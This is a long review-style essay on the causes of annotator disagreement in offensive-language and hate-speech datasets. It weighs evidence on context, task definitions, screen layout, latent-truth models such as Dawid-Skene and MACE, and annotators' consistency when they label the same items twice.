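*Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes the first two results as contrasting, but both could be right. Hardly any of the Wikipedia comments seemed toxic in isolation, so context could rarely make a comment seem less toxic and could mainly reveal hidden insults. The tweets contained much more swearing, and context often showed that it was friendly.

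Only two rows of the table show whether disagreement fell. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no improvement in agreement, but they measured it on only 123 texts. Menini and colleagues, like Xenos and colleagues, show that context changes labels, but not whether it makes annotators agree more.

Yu and colleagues found much larger shifts in 6,846 Reddit replies that they selected by searching for hateful words. Separate groups labelled each reply, with or without its parent comment, as hate, opposition to hate ("counter-hate") or neutral. Of the replies labelled counter-hate by people who saw the parent, 26% were also labelled counter-hate without it, while 55% were labelled neutral and 19% hate. But the team removed the least reliable annotators until agreement reached a set threshold, so the study can't show whether context would have improved agreement.

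### The experiment that measured agreement directly

Ljubešić and colleagues designed their experiment to measure agreement. Ten master's students at the University of Ljubljana, all with long experience labelling hate speech, annotated 10,759 YouTube comments from 100 threads about Covid-19. They gave each comment one of four labels, from acceptable to violent. In the first round they read whole threads. Two weeks later they saw the comments individually, in random order. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and no student saw the same comment twice.

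Median agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.617 with context and 0.582 without it. Agreement was higher with context for eight of the ten students, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Alpha rose more for replies (from 0.548 to 0.600) than for comments that began a discussion (from 0.607 to 0.617). If missing context causes disagreement, replies should gain more from having it, because they depend more on what came before.

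However, the effect is small. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. The students disagreed 41.8% as much as chance would predict without context, and 38.3% as much with it. Seeing the thread therefore removed about 8% of their disagreement, or 12% for replies. The order of the rounds may have contributed if the students were more tired or bored in the second.

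Unclear text may cause more disagreement than these figures show, because reading the thread can't supply a tone of voice or teach an annotator unfamiliar slang, and some jokes remain ambiguous in any context. The students disagreed a good deal even though they were of similar age, nationality and education. That could mean many comments are unclear, but people with similar backgrounds can have different opinions, and these students were reading English as a foreign language.

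More recent results are mixed. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women. They had the language model GPT-4o write a comment before and after each post, created a harmful and a harmless version of each conversation, and kept the 4,302 conversations that passed a quality check. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged whether each text would be toxic to that group. Context reduced disagreement between members and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. On average, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

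The experiment compares two groups' judgments, so it can't show whether individuals within each group agreed more. The conversations were also invented, and a harmful one may introduce an insult that the original post lacked. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that context generally settles disagreements.

### Whether context is itself open to interpretation

These effects may be modest because people also interpret the context differently. Ljubešić and colleagues quote the comment "The deep state is behind this all. They need to be purged", from a video channel known for disinformation. Annotators who saw it alone were split between acceptable and offensive, while those who saw the thread were split between offensive and violent. The thread made the comment seem worse, but annotators still had to decide whether "purged" meant killed or dismissed.

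In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined how often context helps. One of them reread the 1,070 tweets in Menini and colleagues' data whose majority label had changed and assigned a reason to each change.

| Reason for the change | Share |
|---|---|
| Context was necessary to judge the tweet | 55% |
| Annotators had misjudged the tweet without context, though it was clear | 21% |
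| The tweet was unclear with or without context | 14% |
| Context misled the annotators | 10% |

By this count, context was necessary for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the whole dataset. The figure depends on one person's judgement, and it excludes tweets where context changed some votes but not the majority.

It can also be unclear whether annotators were misled or were expressing an opinion. One tweet in the last category called a man "a disgusting excuse for a human", in a thread about a president accused of sexually assaulting women. Annotators labelled it toxic when it was shown alone and not toxic when it was shown in the thread. Anuchitanukul and colleagues treat the second label as a mistake, but the annotators may have understood the insult and thought the man deserved it. In that case, the thread both clarified who the target was and allowed annotators' political opinions to affect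 the label.

Adding more context also creates problems. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found in early trials that workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore them all. Yu and colleagues showed annotators only the parent comment, partly because a full conversation can influence annotators' stance. Yet Ljubešić and colleagues found that the most extreme label changes, between acceptable and violent, usually depended on the video and the discussion as a whole, which a single parent comment would not reveal.

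The objection weakens the case for context but does not defeat it. The Ljubljana students agreed more when they read the threads, which suggests that threads removed more uncertainty than they created. The gain was largest for replies, so a general improvement in concentration is a less likely explanation.

### Signs of disagreement in the words themselves

If disagreement begins in the text, it should be predictable from the text, and to some extent it is. The five classifiers that Leonardelli and colleagues used to select tweets partly predicted how much people would agree, and an older type of language model did almost as well. The classifiers had no information about the annotators, so their predictions must have come from something in the tweets. That need not have been unclear wording, because a politician's name could also predict disagreement.

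*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that expert annotators generally disagreed more about posts that named a social group, but when a post was hateful, they agreed more if it named one. One likely reason is that naming a group makes an openly hateful post fit the definition of hate speech, whereas in other posts the reader has to decide whether the mention is an attack. A list of risky words would therefore predict disagreement poorly without the rest of the sentence.

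*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* looks for signs of ambiguity inside a language model trained on the majority labels of the Leonardelli dataset. The model represents each tweet as an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, and tweets it treats as similar have similar embeddings. The Mapper technique arranges the embeddings along one measure, divides that measure into 40 overlapping intervals and groups similar tweets within each interval. It then links groups that share a tweet, producing a map of connected regions. In the table below, a region is "pure" if at least 90% of its tweets have the same label.

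| Votes | Regions pure by majority label | Regions pure by model's prediction | Tweets with an offensive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 31.5% | 98.0% | 45.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 54.8% | 98.0% | 39.6% |
| 5 to 0 | 81.8% | 99.5% | 21.1% |

Among tweets on which annotators split 3 to 2, the model gives nearly every region a single label, although the annotators' majority labels are mixed within most regions. This is good evidence that the model's predictions conceal disagreement, but weaker evidence that ambiguous language causes it. The unanimous tweets are mostly harmless, so their regions would often have nearly uniform labels even if the model grouped the tweets badly. A single vote can also flip a 3 to 2 majority, so similar tweets would receive different labels even if every annotator understood them perfectly and disagreed only about what is offensive.

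## The view that the definition of the task causes it

Two annotators can understand a tweet the same way, hold the same opinions and still label it differently, because they are answering different questions. One takes "Is this offensive?" to mean "Does this offend you?", and the other "Would a platform's rules forbid this?" A reader who found the Fox News tweet funny could easily say no to the question about her feelings and yes to the one about the rules. If this happens often, dataset builders cause much of the disagreement by asking an open question, and they could prevent it by asking a narrower one.

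### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation invites annotators to judge each text by their own beliefs, as in an opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set their beliefs aside and apply a single one that the dataset builders have written into the guidelines. Disagreement in a descriptive dataset may mean that annotators hold different beliefs about the text, while in a prescriptive dataset it means that the builders need to fix a problem, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the text properly.

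They argue that most builders have aimed for neither, and so produce labels that don't represent public opinion or follow a consistent rule. Their appendix places 11 datasets of abusive English text between the two extremes. The dataset of Zampieri and colleagues leans prescriptive because it lists formal criteria such as profanity, but its guidelines are very brief. A 2017 collection of hateful tweets by Thomas Davidson and co-authors fits neither description, because its short definition includes subjective criteria such as the writer's perceived intent. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of the 135 datasets in their survey report no definition of hate speech.

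The Leonardelli dataset also mixes the two approaches. Telling workers to set their opinions aside is prescriptive, but the short definition left them to decide what counts as an insult. A guideline on whether companies count as targets might have resolved the disagreement over the Fox News tweet.

### An experiment with three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on 60 crowd-workers in Britain. They randomly divided the workers into three groups of ten men and ten women. Every group saw the same 200 tweets in the same order and labelled each one as hateful or not. The team selected the tweets from the Davidson collection, using only those on which the original three annotators had split 2 to 1.

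| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

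On average, two annotators from the descriptive group disagreed on 26% of the tweets, and two from the prescriptive group disagreed on 6%. The detailed instructions removed about three quarters of the disagreement. In the Ljubljana experiment, seeing the whole thread removed about 8% of the disagreement. The comparison is loose because Röttger and colleagues picked tweets that had already divided people, but the difference is large.

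The agreement and kappa figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of answers in the descriptive group and 17% in the prescriptive group, so the guidelines didn't raise agreement by leading everyone to call nearly everything harmless.

The control group is the most informative about existing datasets because, for many of them, annotators also received a short definition and little else. Its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets divided their members. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with thin instructions tend to fall back on their own views.

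Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had found a similar result with 56 people and 20 German tweets about refugees. They showed Twitter's rule on hateful conduct to 25 of the participants, chosen at random, and gave the other 31 no definition. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Participants who saw the rule did want to ban more of the tweets, 33% compared with 18% in the other group.

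In the British experiment, the control group's prompt, as printed in the appendix, lacks the sentence telling annotators to ignore their feelings, so that sentence could have contributed to the prescriptive group's high agreement along with the guidelines. The sentence probably isn't enough by itself to produce high agreement, since Leonardelli and colleagues gave a similar instruction and their workers still disagreed often.

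These results are compatible with the view that annotators' own judgement causes disagreement. Annotators in the prescriptive group presumably had opinions as varied as everyone else's, but they had much less chance to use them. Differences of opinion lead to disagreement when the task lets annotators rely on their opinions. A coder who attributes a split to Personal bias could therefore be right about what the annotators relied on, even though better guidelines would have prevented the split. The 66% that Sandri and colleagues attributed to Subjectivity may include many such cases.

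### What each kind of label is good for

Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know what people believe and which texts divide them. In an eight-country survey that Röttger and colleagues cite, people judged sexually explicit language very differently, but people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. Developers can also use descriptive labels to model several points of view, or to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision.

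The main drawback of descriptive labeling is that a representative picture of opinion about a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, far more than most datasets have. One of the few studies on that scale collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. Mistakes are also harder to find in descriptive labels, because a dissenting label may reflect a sincere opinion.

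Prescriptive labels suit a company that has to enforce one policy. The guidelines define the correct answer, so builders can find and fix errors, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it. But such guidelines are hard to write. Facebook's were 300 pages long, according to a 2021 leak, and annotators need training and time to use anything that long. The guidelines still won't cover some posts, and annotators will have to use their own judgement for those.

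*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most existing datasets ought to be prescriptive, because developers use them to train models that must sort posts consistently. It concedes that experts disagree even when they apply criminal law, where the rules are most prescriptive. Good guidelines should therefore greatly reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

### Hate and offence as different concepts

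Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object to treating hate speech as a matter of personal judgement. They argue that offence differs in kind from "isms", their term for racism, sexism and similar prejudices. Offence is a feeling, and only the person who has it knows how strong it is. An American is more likely than a European to take offence when someone burns the American flag, and neither is mistaken. Isms depend on stereotypes that a society shares and that researchers can observe and catalogue. Whether a sentence repeats such a stereotype depends on the society and the time, not on the reader's feelings.

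A text can therefore be hateful or offensive without being both. "Women need to be protected" may offend hardly anyone, but on this account it is sexist because it implies that women are inferior. Conversely, an article about swearing could quote a slur that upsets some readers without expressing any prejudice.

If they are right, an annotator who sees nothing wrong with a sexist sentence hasn't contributed another valid perspective. She may lack the experience needed to recognise the stereotype, or she may agree with the sentence and not want to think of herself as sexist. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Giving every view of racism equal weight would then be a mistake, and a majority vote would make it worse whenever those who recognise the prejudice are outnumbered.

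They propose collecting separate labels for hate and offence. Builders could ask whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group instead of whether it is sexist. Builders should also recruit subject experts or people with relevant experience, and let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge an item.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to disagreement in the Leonardelli dataset, because the annotators there labelled offensive language, which Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves consider subjective. It applies better to hate speech, but even there shared norms are hard to use as a standard for correct labels. The three researchers admit that norms are unclear in borderline cases, that datasets often concentrate on those cases, and that belonging to a targeted group doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise prejudice against it. When a society is divided over whether a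 remark is sexist, someone still has to decide whose norm to apply.

They also doubt that guidelines can make up for missing experience. The high agreement in the British experiment is compatible with this doubt, because guidelines can make labels consistent without making them correct. Twenty people who all overlook a coded insult, for example, will agree perfectly.

One recent experiment casts some doubt on recruitment as a remedy. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate the harm in posts about immigration, religion or gender, designed to read differently to people with different experiences. Half the annotators had direct experience of the subject, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. The task made more difference. Before rating anything, 60 of the annotators discussed their experiences with a chatbot, which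 then gave them a written summary to keep beside them. Their average rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.78 for those who went straight to the posts, and they agreed with one another less (alpha fell from 0.11 to 0.07). Both alphas are close to zero because the posts were chosen to divide people, and the sample was small. Still, the task view predicts the increase in disagreement when people are invited to draw on their own lives, as well as the decrease found when they are told to follow a rule.

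### Who writes the rule

Perspectivists reply that whoever writes the rule still has to choose between competing views. In an early statement of this position, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call for datasets to incorporate the opinions of the people who label them. On that view, strict guidelines replace everyone else's opinion with that of the dataset's builders. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues likewise describe ground truth as the product of "deliberate and often invisible choices", many of which builders make before anyone labels a post.

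Rules also change. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both revised their policies on transphobic speech. A post could therefore be hateful under the old policy and acceptable under the new one, even though neither the text nor its readers had changed. Models trained on a dataset labelled under the old policy would still learn that policy.

Röttger and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that guidelines can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing them, but they count it as an advantage that readers can at least see which belief the labels reflect. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, make a related point about their own side. When builders give no definition and simply count votes, they still set a line between acceptable and unacceptable speech, but an unwritten one that is hard to challenge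 even if it is plainly unfair. The paper asks builders to state openly which disagreements they will accept as legitimate.

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth, because a sincere label is evidence about the annotator's state of mind and not necessarily about the text. He adds that collecting more opinions doesn't give annotators more power, since the project manager still controls the annotation guide and the work remains repetitive and badly paid.

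The dispute about authority matters for deciding what a gold label should represent, but it does little to weaken the claim that the task definition causes disagreement. If anything, the perspectivist reply depends on that claim. Whoever writes the rule has power over the labels only because annotators given a detailed rule largely follow it.

### The line between hate and offence in HateXplain

If definitions cause disagreement, votes should split where two labels are hard to tell apart. Muhumuza and colleagues looked for this pattern in HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), whose annotators chose between hate speech, offensive and normal. Mathew, Saha and colleagues had given the annotators a definition of each label and several worked examples, and had admitted only 253 of the 621 people who took a trial task, but Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.46. Agreement was similarly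 low for the same three labels in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50.

Muhumuza and colleagues found 950 posts in the HateXplain test set on which the annotators disagreed. In 405 of them (42.6%), every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". They infer that annotators have different thresholds for when offensive language becomes hate speech, and that majority voting discards the minority's judgments.

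The chi-square test they cite as support (χ² = 135.2, p < 0.0001) compares how often annotators disagreed on posts with different majority labels, which is a different question. They disagreed 67.9% of the time when the majority chose "offensive", 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". One would expect these rates to differ, because "offensive" is the middle category and a dissenter can think the post is worse or less bad, while the other two labels each have only one neighbour.

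Mathew and colleagues dropped the 919 posts that received three different labels, so every remaining disagreement is a 2 to 1 split. If annotators had chosen labels at random, in proportion to how common each majority label is, about 24% of the split posts would have divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". The actual share was 42.6%, so disagreements are concentrated between these two labels more than chance would predict.

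It still doesn't show that the line between hate and offence causes the most disagreement. The labels form a scale of severity, and people who place posts on it imprecisely will mostly confuse neighbouring labels. If all the disagreements were between neighbours and divided evenly, each of the two boundaries would account for half of them. The other 545 split posts have at least one "normal" vote, but Muhumuza and colleagues don't report how often the opposing vote was "offensive" and how often it was "hate speech", so the line between normal and offensive could cause just as much disagreement.

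The counts support the task view more simply. Suppose Mathew and colleagues had asked only whether each post was offensive, with hate speech included, and the annotators had otherwise judged as before. The votes on all 405 posts would have been unanimous, and the share of the test set with a split vote would have fallen from 49% to 28%. This doesn't mean the labels should be merged, because a platform may want to remove hate speech and leave ordinary swearing alone.

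#### What the highlighted words show

Muhumuza and colleagues also tried to rule out careless reading. HateXplain records which words annotators highlighted as reasons for a label, so the team measured the overlap between pairs of annotators by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team concludes that annotators noticed the same evidence and weighed it differently.

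The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights makes this less convincing. Annotators highlighted words only after the majority vote had classed a post as hateful or offensive, and they were told to justify that final class. An outvoted annotator may therefore have been defending a label she had rejected. According to a footnote, the original annotator was not always available, so some highlights came from other people. Two people justifying the same verdict on a short post will naturally pick the same slur. The overlap suggests that people agree about which words matter, but it can't show that the outvoted annotator had a different threshold.

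Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a 2 to 1 split could also be an error, since each post had only three annotators and there is no information about who they were. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain test posts on which a model had contradicted the gold label. They judged 335 of them problematic, partly because annotators had drawn the line between hate and offence inconsistently. Either vague definitions or careless labelling would produce that inconsistency.

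#### What three training methods achieved

In the last part of the study, Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT and scored each against the majority label. One learned from majority labels. Another learned from soft labels, which record the share of annotators choosing each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Gap in points | Accuracy, hate/offensive splits | Confidence when wrong on those splits |
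|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 | 55.3% | 49.5% |

None of the methods closed the gap, and modelling individual annotators widened it. But the model of individual annotators was much less confident when it was wrong, which would help a platform decide which posts to send to a person. Muhumuza and colleagues note that averaging the outputs may have removed minority views that the model had learned.

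They conclude that the problem is in the labels and that builders should fix it during annotation. But some of the gap follows from the scoring. Suppose 60% of potential annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split 2 to 1, the majority label will be "hate speech" only 60% of the time. A model that always gave the more popular answer would score 60% on such posts, close to what these models achieved. The low scores are good evidence that the majority label is unstable when votes split, but they don't show why the votes split.

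All three models were slightly more accurate on the 405 posts that split annotators between hate and offence than on the other 545 split posts, where the published figures imply accuracies between 54% and 57%.

Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the labels with a graded scale of harm, which they predict would reduce disagreement among annotators. However, when participants in Ross and colleagues' study rated how offensive each tweet was on a six-point scale, they agreed as poorly as they did on the yes-or-no questions.

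### How the layout of the question changes the labels

Dataset builders can change the labels by rearranging the screen, even if they keep their definitions fixed. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 American crowd-workers label 3,000 tweets from the Davidson collection. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the team randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts. Each tweet received three judgments per layout.

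| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Workers could tick both boxes, but some may have stopped after one. Seeing the options together may also have made workers focus on the difference between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

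In both pairs of layouts, workers also found more hate speech when the question about it came first. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and co-authors (2022) in which the difference was larger. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The apparent purpose of a label can have a similar effect. Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. Annotators for most datasets have to guess what their labels are for. Those who think a label will get a post deleted may hesitate in the same way, and those who imagine a different purpose may not.

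Layout can't explain a split vote as directly as an unclear purpose can, because all the annotators of a dataset normally see the same screen. But it can push a borderline post towards or away from an even split, and it can make two datasets with identical definitions disagree. Layout had only a modest effect on models when Kern and colleagues trained BERT on each set of labels and tested it on all five sets together. Balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on offensive and on harmless tweets) ranged from 77% to 80%, and was lowest for the model trained on the single-screen labels.

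Some of the differences may have nothing to do with how people understood the task. In the last two layouts, workers answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then saw all the tweets again with the other question. Workers who got a question second applied its label less often than workers who got it first, and Kern and colleagues suspect that they were tired or bored by then.

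## The view that careless or inconsistent labelling causes it

An annotator who is tired, bored or in a hurry will sometimes click the wrong button, even when the text and the instructions are clear. The traditional view is that each item has one true label and that disagreement is measurement error, like the slightly different readings of thermometers in the same room. On this view, either two or three of the five annotators were wrong about the Fox News tweet, and the only problem is to find out which.

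### Estimating the true label from unreliable annotators

Majority voting gives careless annotators the same weight as careful ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate even when nobody knows the true answers. They used patient records in which different doctors had taken the same patients' histories.

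The problem looks circular, because the true labels would reveal who is accurate, and knowing who is accurate would help to reveal the true labels. The method alternates between the two. For offensive language it would work like this:

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional ones. Estimate how often she calls an offensive item harmless and how often she calls a harmless item offensive. Also estimate what share of all items is offensive.
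3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is offensive.
4. Repeat step 2 with the new probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Researchers call this a latent-truth model, because it treats the true label as latent, or hidden. Suppose it has estimated that three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whatever the true label. The first votes "offensive" and the other two vote "not offensive". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, step 3 compares two products:

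- offensive: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- not offensive: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the tweet is offensive is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, so the model labels it offensive despite the majority vote. With these accuracies, it would take six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one.

The result also depends on how common offensive tweets are. If only 11% of tweets were offensive, roughly the projected share in the pool that Leonardelli and colleagues sampled, the same three votes would give a probability of 0.33 and the majority label would stand.

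*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, explains another benefit of estimating two error rates per annotator. An annotator who calls tweets offensive far too readily is often wrong, but her rare "not offensive" votes are strong evidence that a tweet is not offensive. If an annotator's answers have nothing to do with the tweet, they have no effect on the calculation.

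Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, adapted the idea to crowd-workers who click quickly to earn more. Their model assumes that each item has a true label, with every label equally likely. On each item, an annotator either tries or "spams", and each annotator has her own probability of trying. If she tries, she always gives the true label. If she spams, she ignores the item and follows a habit, such as choosing the first option. The software uses the annotators' labels to estimate their probabilities of trying, their habits and the true labels. In the example above, an annotator who guesses evenly when spamming would need to try on 80% of tweets to be right 90% of the time, and on 20% of tweets to be right 60% of the time.

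Hovy and colleagues admit that real workers can try and still be wrong, but they left this out of the model to keep the number of parameters small. They tested the model on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. It recovered 93% of the correct labels on one task, compared with 90% for majority voting, and 94% on another, compared with 93%. On the third, both methods recovered 99%. The model's estimates of how likely each worker was to try had a correlation of about 0.9 with the workers' real accuracy. Its advantage over majority voting was much larger in simulations with many spammers.

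### How the model treats a sincere minority

In all three of those tasks, experts could supply the answers, such as which sense of a word a sentence used. They may not be able to do so for offensive language. Ten careful annotators who label 100 tweets might all agree that 20 are offensive and 40 are harmless. The other 40 might contain swearing aimed at nobody, which seven annotators always consider harmless and three always consider offensive.

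No annotator has made a mistake, but a latent-truth model will treat the seven annotators' labels as correct and estimate that the other three are right only 60% of the time. Under MACE, the best fit is that each of the three spams on half the tweets, habitually clicking "offensive".

The results can be worse than under majority voting. Suppose a new tweet with untargeted swearing goes to two of the three annotators and one of the seven. A majority vote would return "offensive". The model would return "not offensive", because it has learned to give the one annotator's label more weight than the other two combined. It used the same arithmetic to correct two poor annotators in the earlier example.

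This is a fault only if the labels are meant to be descriptive. If prescriptive guidelines allow untargeted swearing, the three annotators have misapplied them and the model should discount their votes.

Xu and Jurgens trace the problem to the formula these models share, which has one hidden label per item and so treats disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators. They describe a recent alternative, NUTMEG (2025), that estimates a separate true label for each demographic group. This protects a minority whose members share a recorded trait such as age or gender. It would not help the three annotators above if they shared only a dislike of swearing.

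### Asking the same people twice

Researchers can learn something about why annotators disagree by measuring intra-annotator agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. Someone with a firm opinion should give the same answer two weeks later, while someone who clicks at random often won't.

Researchers rarely measure whether annotators give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported this, only one of them about abusive language. Most of the 56 repeated the items within a single session, so annotators may well have remembered their first answers.

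Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing only items on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly. The Leonardelli dataset supplied the offensive-language items. The other three datasets were for judging the sentiment of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether an expression refers to something. American crowd-workers with perfect approval records labelled the items and were invited back after two weeks for a second round. Of the 30 who started, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

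Across the four tasks, annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. For offensive language, they repeated it 74.4% of the time, while two different annotators agreed 68.3% of the time. Agreement was low after correcting for chance, with an average kappa of 0.27 within annotators and 0.05 between them. A few bad workers can't explain the inconsistency, because the least consistent person repeated 67.5% of her labels and the most consistent only 81.5%.

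An earlier experiment by Gavin Abercrombie, Dirk Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran (2023) produced almost the same result for hate speech. Annotators on the same platforms, with a similar interval between rounds, repeated 74.5% of their labels.

### What repetition can show

Comparing the two kinds of disagreement reveals how much annotators really differ from one another. Suppose annotator j calls a certain tweet offensive with probability p_j, and every label is independent of the others. Her two labels will differ if she says "offensive" and then "not offensive", or the reverse:

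disagreement with oneself = 2p_j(1 − p_j)

Now take two annotators at random from a large pool. If m is the average of p_j across the pool, then

disagreement between annotators = 2m(1 − m)

To compare them, average the first expression over the pool. The average of p_j² is m² + V, where V is the variance of p_j, so average disagreement with oneself is 2m(1 − m) − 2V. Subtracting gives

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = 2V

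The difference is zero if all annotators are equally likely to say "offensive", and it grows as their stable tendencies differ more. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Tweet | Probability of saying "offensive" | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | 2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for half the pool, 0.1 for the rest | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| B | 0.7 for half the pool, 0.3 for the rest | 50% | 42% | 8% |
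| C | 0.5 for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0% |

People split into two camps over tweet A, while everyone is undecided about tweet C. But five people who label each tweet once are equally likely to split 3 to 2 on any of the three, so the votes in the Leonardelli dataset aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Applying the formula to the figures from the four tasks gives the following estimates. The last column divides 2V by the disagreement between annotators.

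| Task | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | 2V | Share due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0% | 34% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3% | 18% |

About four fifths of the disagreement over offensive language would therefore remain if each annotator were compared only with herself. This estimate is rough because it is based on 50 tweets. Judging by how much agreement varied between tweets, stable differences between annotators could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly 40% of the disagreement.

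This counts against the view that annotators' own judgement causes most disagreement. Sandri and colleagues attributed 66% of split votes from the same dataset to annotators' identities and beliefs, which hardly change in two weeks. The two figures measure different things, since one counts tweets and the other counts disagreements between pairs of labels. An annotator's politics might also make her more likely to call a tweet offensive even if she is unsure about it. But if firm opinions caused most of the splits, annotators should have repeated their labels much more often.

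Memory would make the problem worse. The derivation assumes that the second label is independent of the first, but an annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it. If annotators did this 40% of the time for tweet C, their disagreement with themselves would fall from 50% to 30%, and the formula would indicate stable differences where none exist. Some of the 19% may come from memory. Two earlier studies in the review found that consistency declined as the interval grew, which is why Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks. A genuine change of opinion between the rounds would have the opposite effect and hide stable differences.

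Annotators can also be inconsistent without being careless. Someone may read a sarcastic tweet literally one week and notice the joke the next, or may find a mild insult so close to her own limit that she could label it either way. A worker who always clicks "not offensive" without reading is careless but perfectly consistent, so her habit counts as a stable difference in the formula.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to diagnose individual items. Low agreement between annotators who were each consistent would indicate subjectivity, and low agreement on both measures would indicate ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. On this scheme, 18% of the offensive-language items were subjective and 30% ambiguous. But these results did not match the judgments of two researchers who read and classified the items. One possible reason is that each item had only 16 repeated labels,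 so about half of the variation in consistency between items could be chance.

### Checking consistency without repeating items

Collecting labels twice is expensive, so the usual check is a cheaper one, which is to look for annotators who disagree with everyone else. This can remove people with unusual opinions. Hovy and colleagues note that it also has no natural stopping point, because removing the annotator who agrees least always raises agreement, however good or bad her work is.

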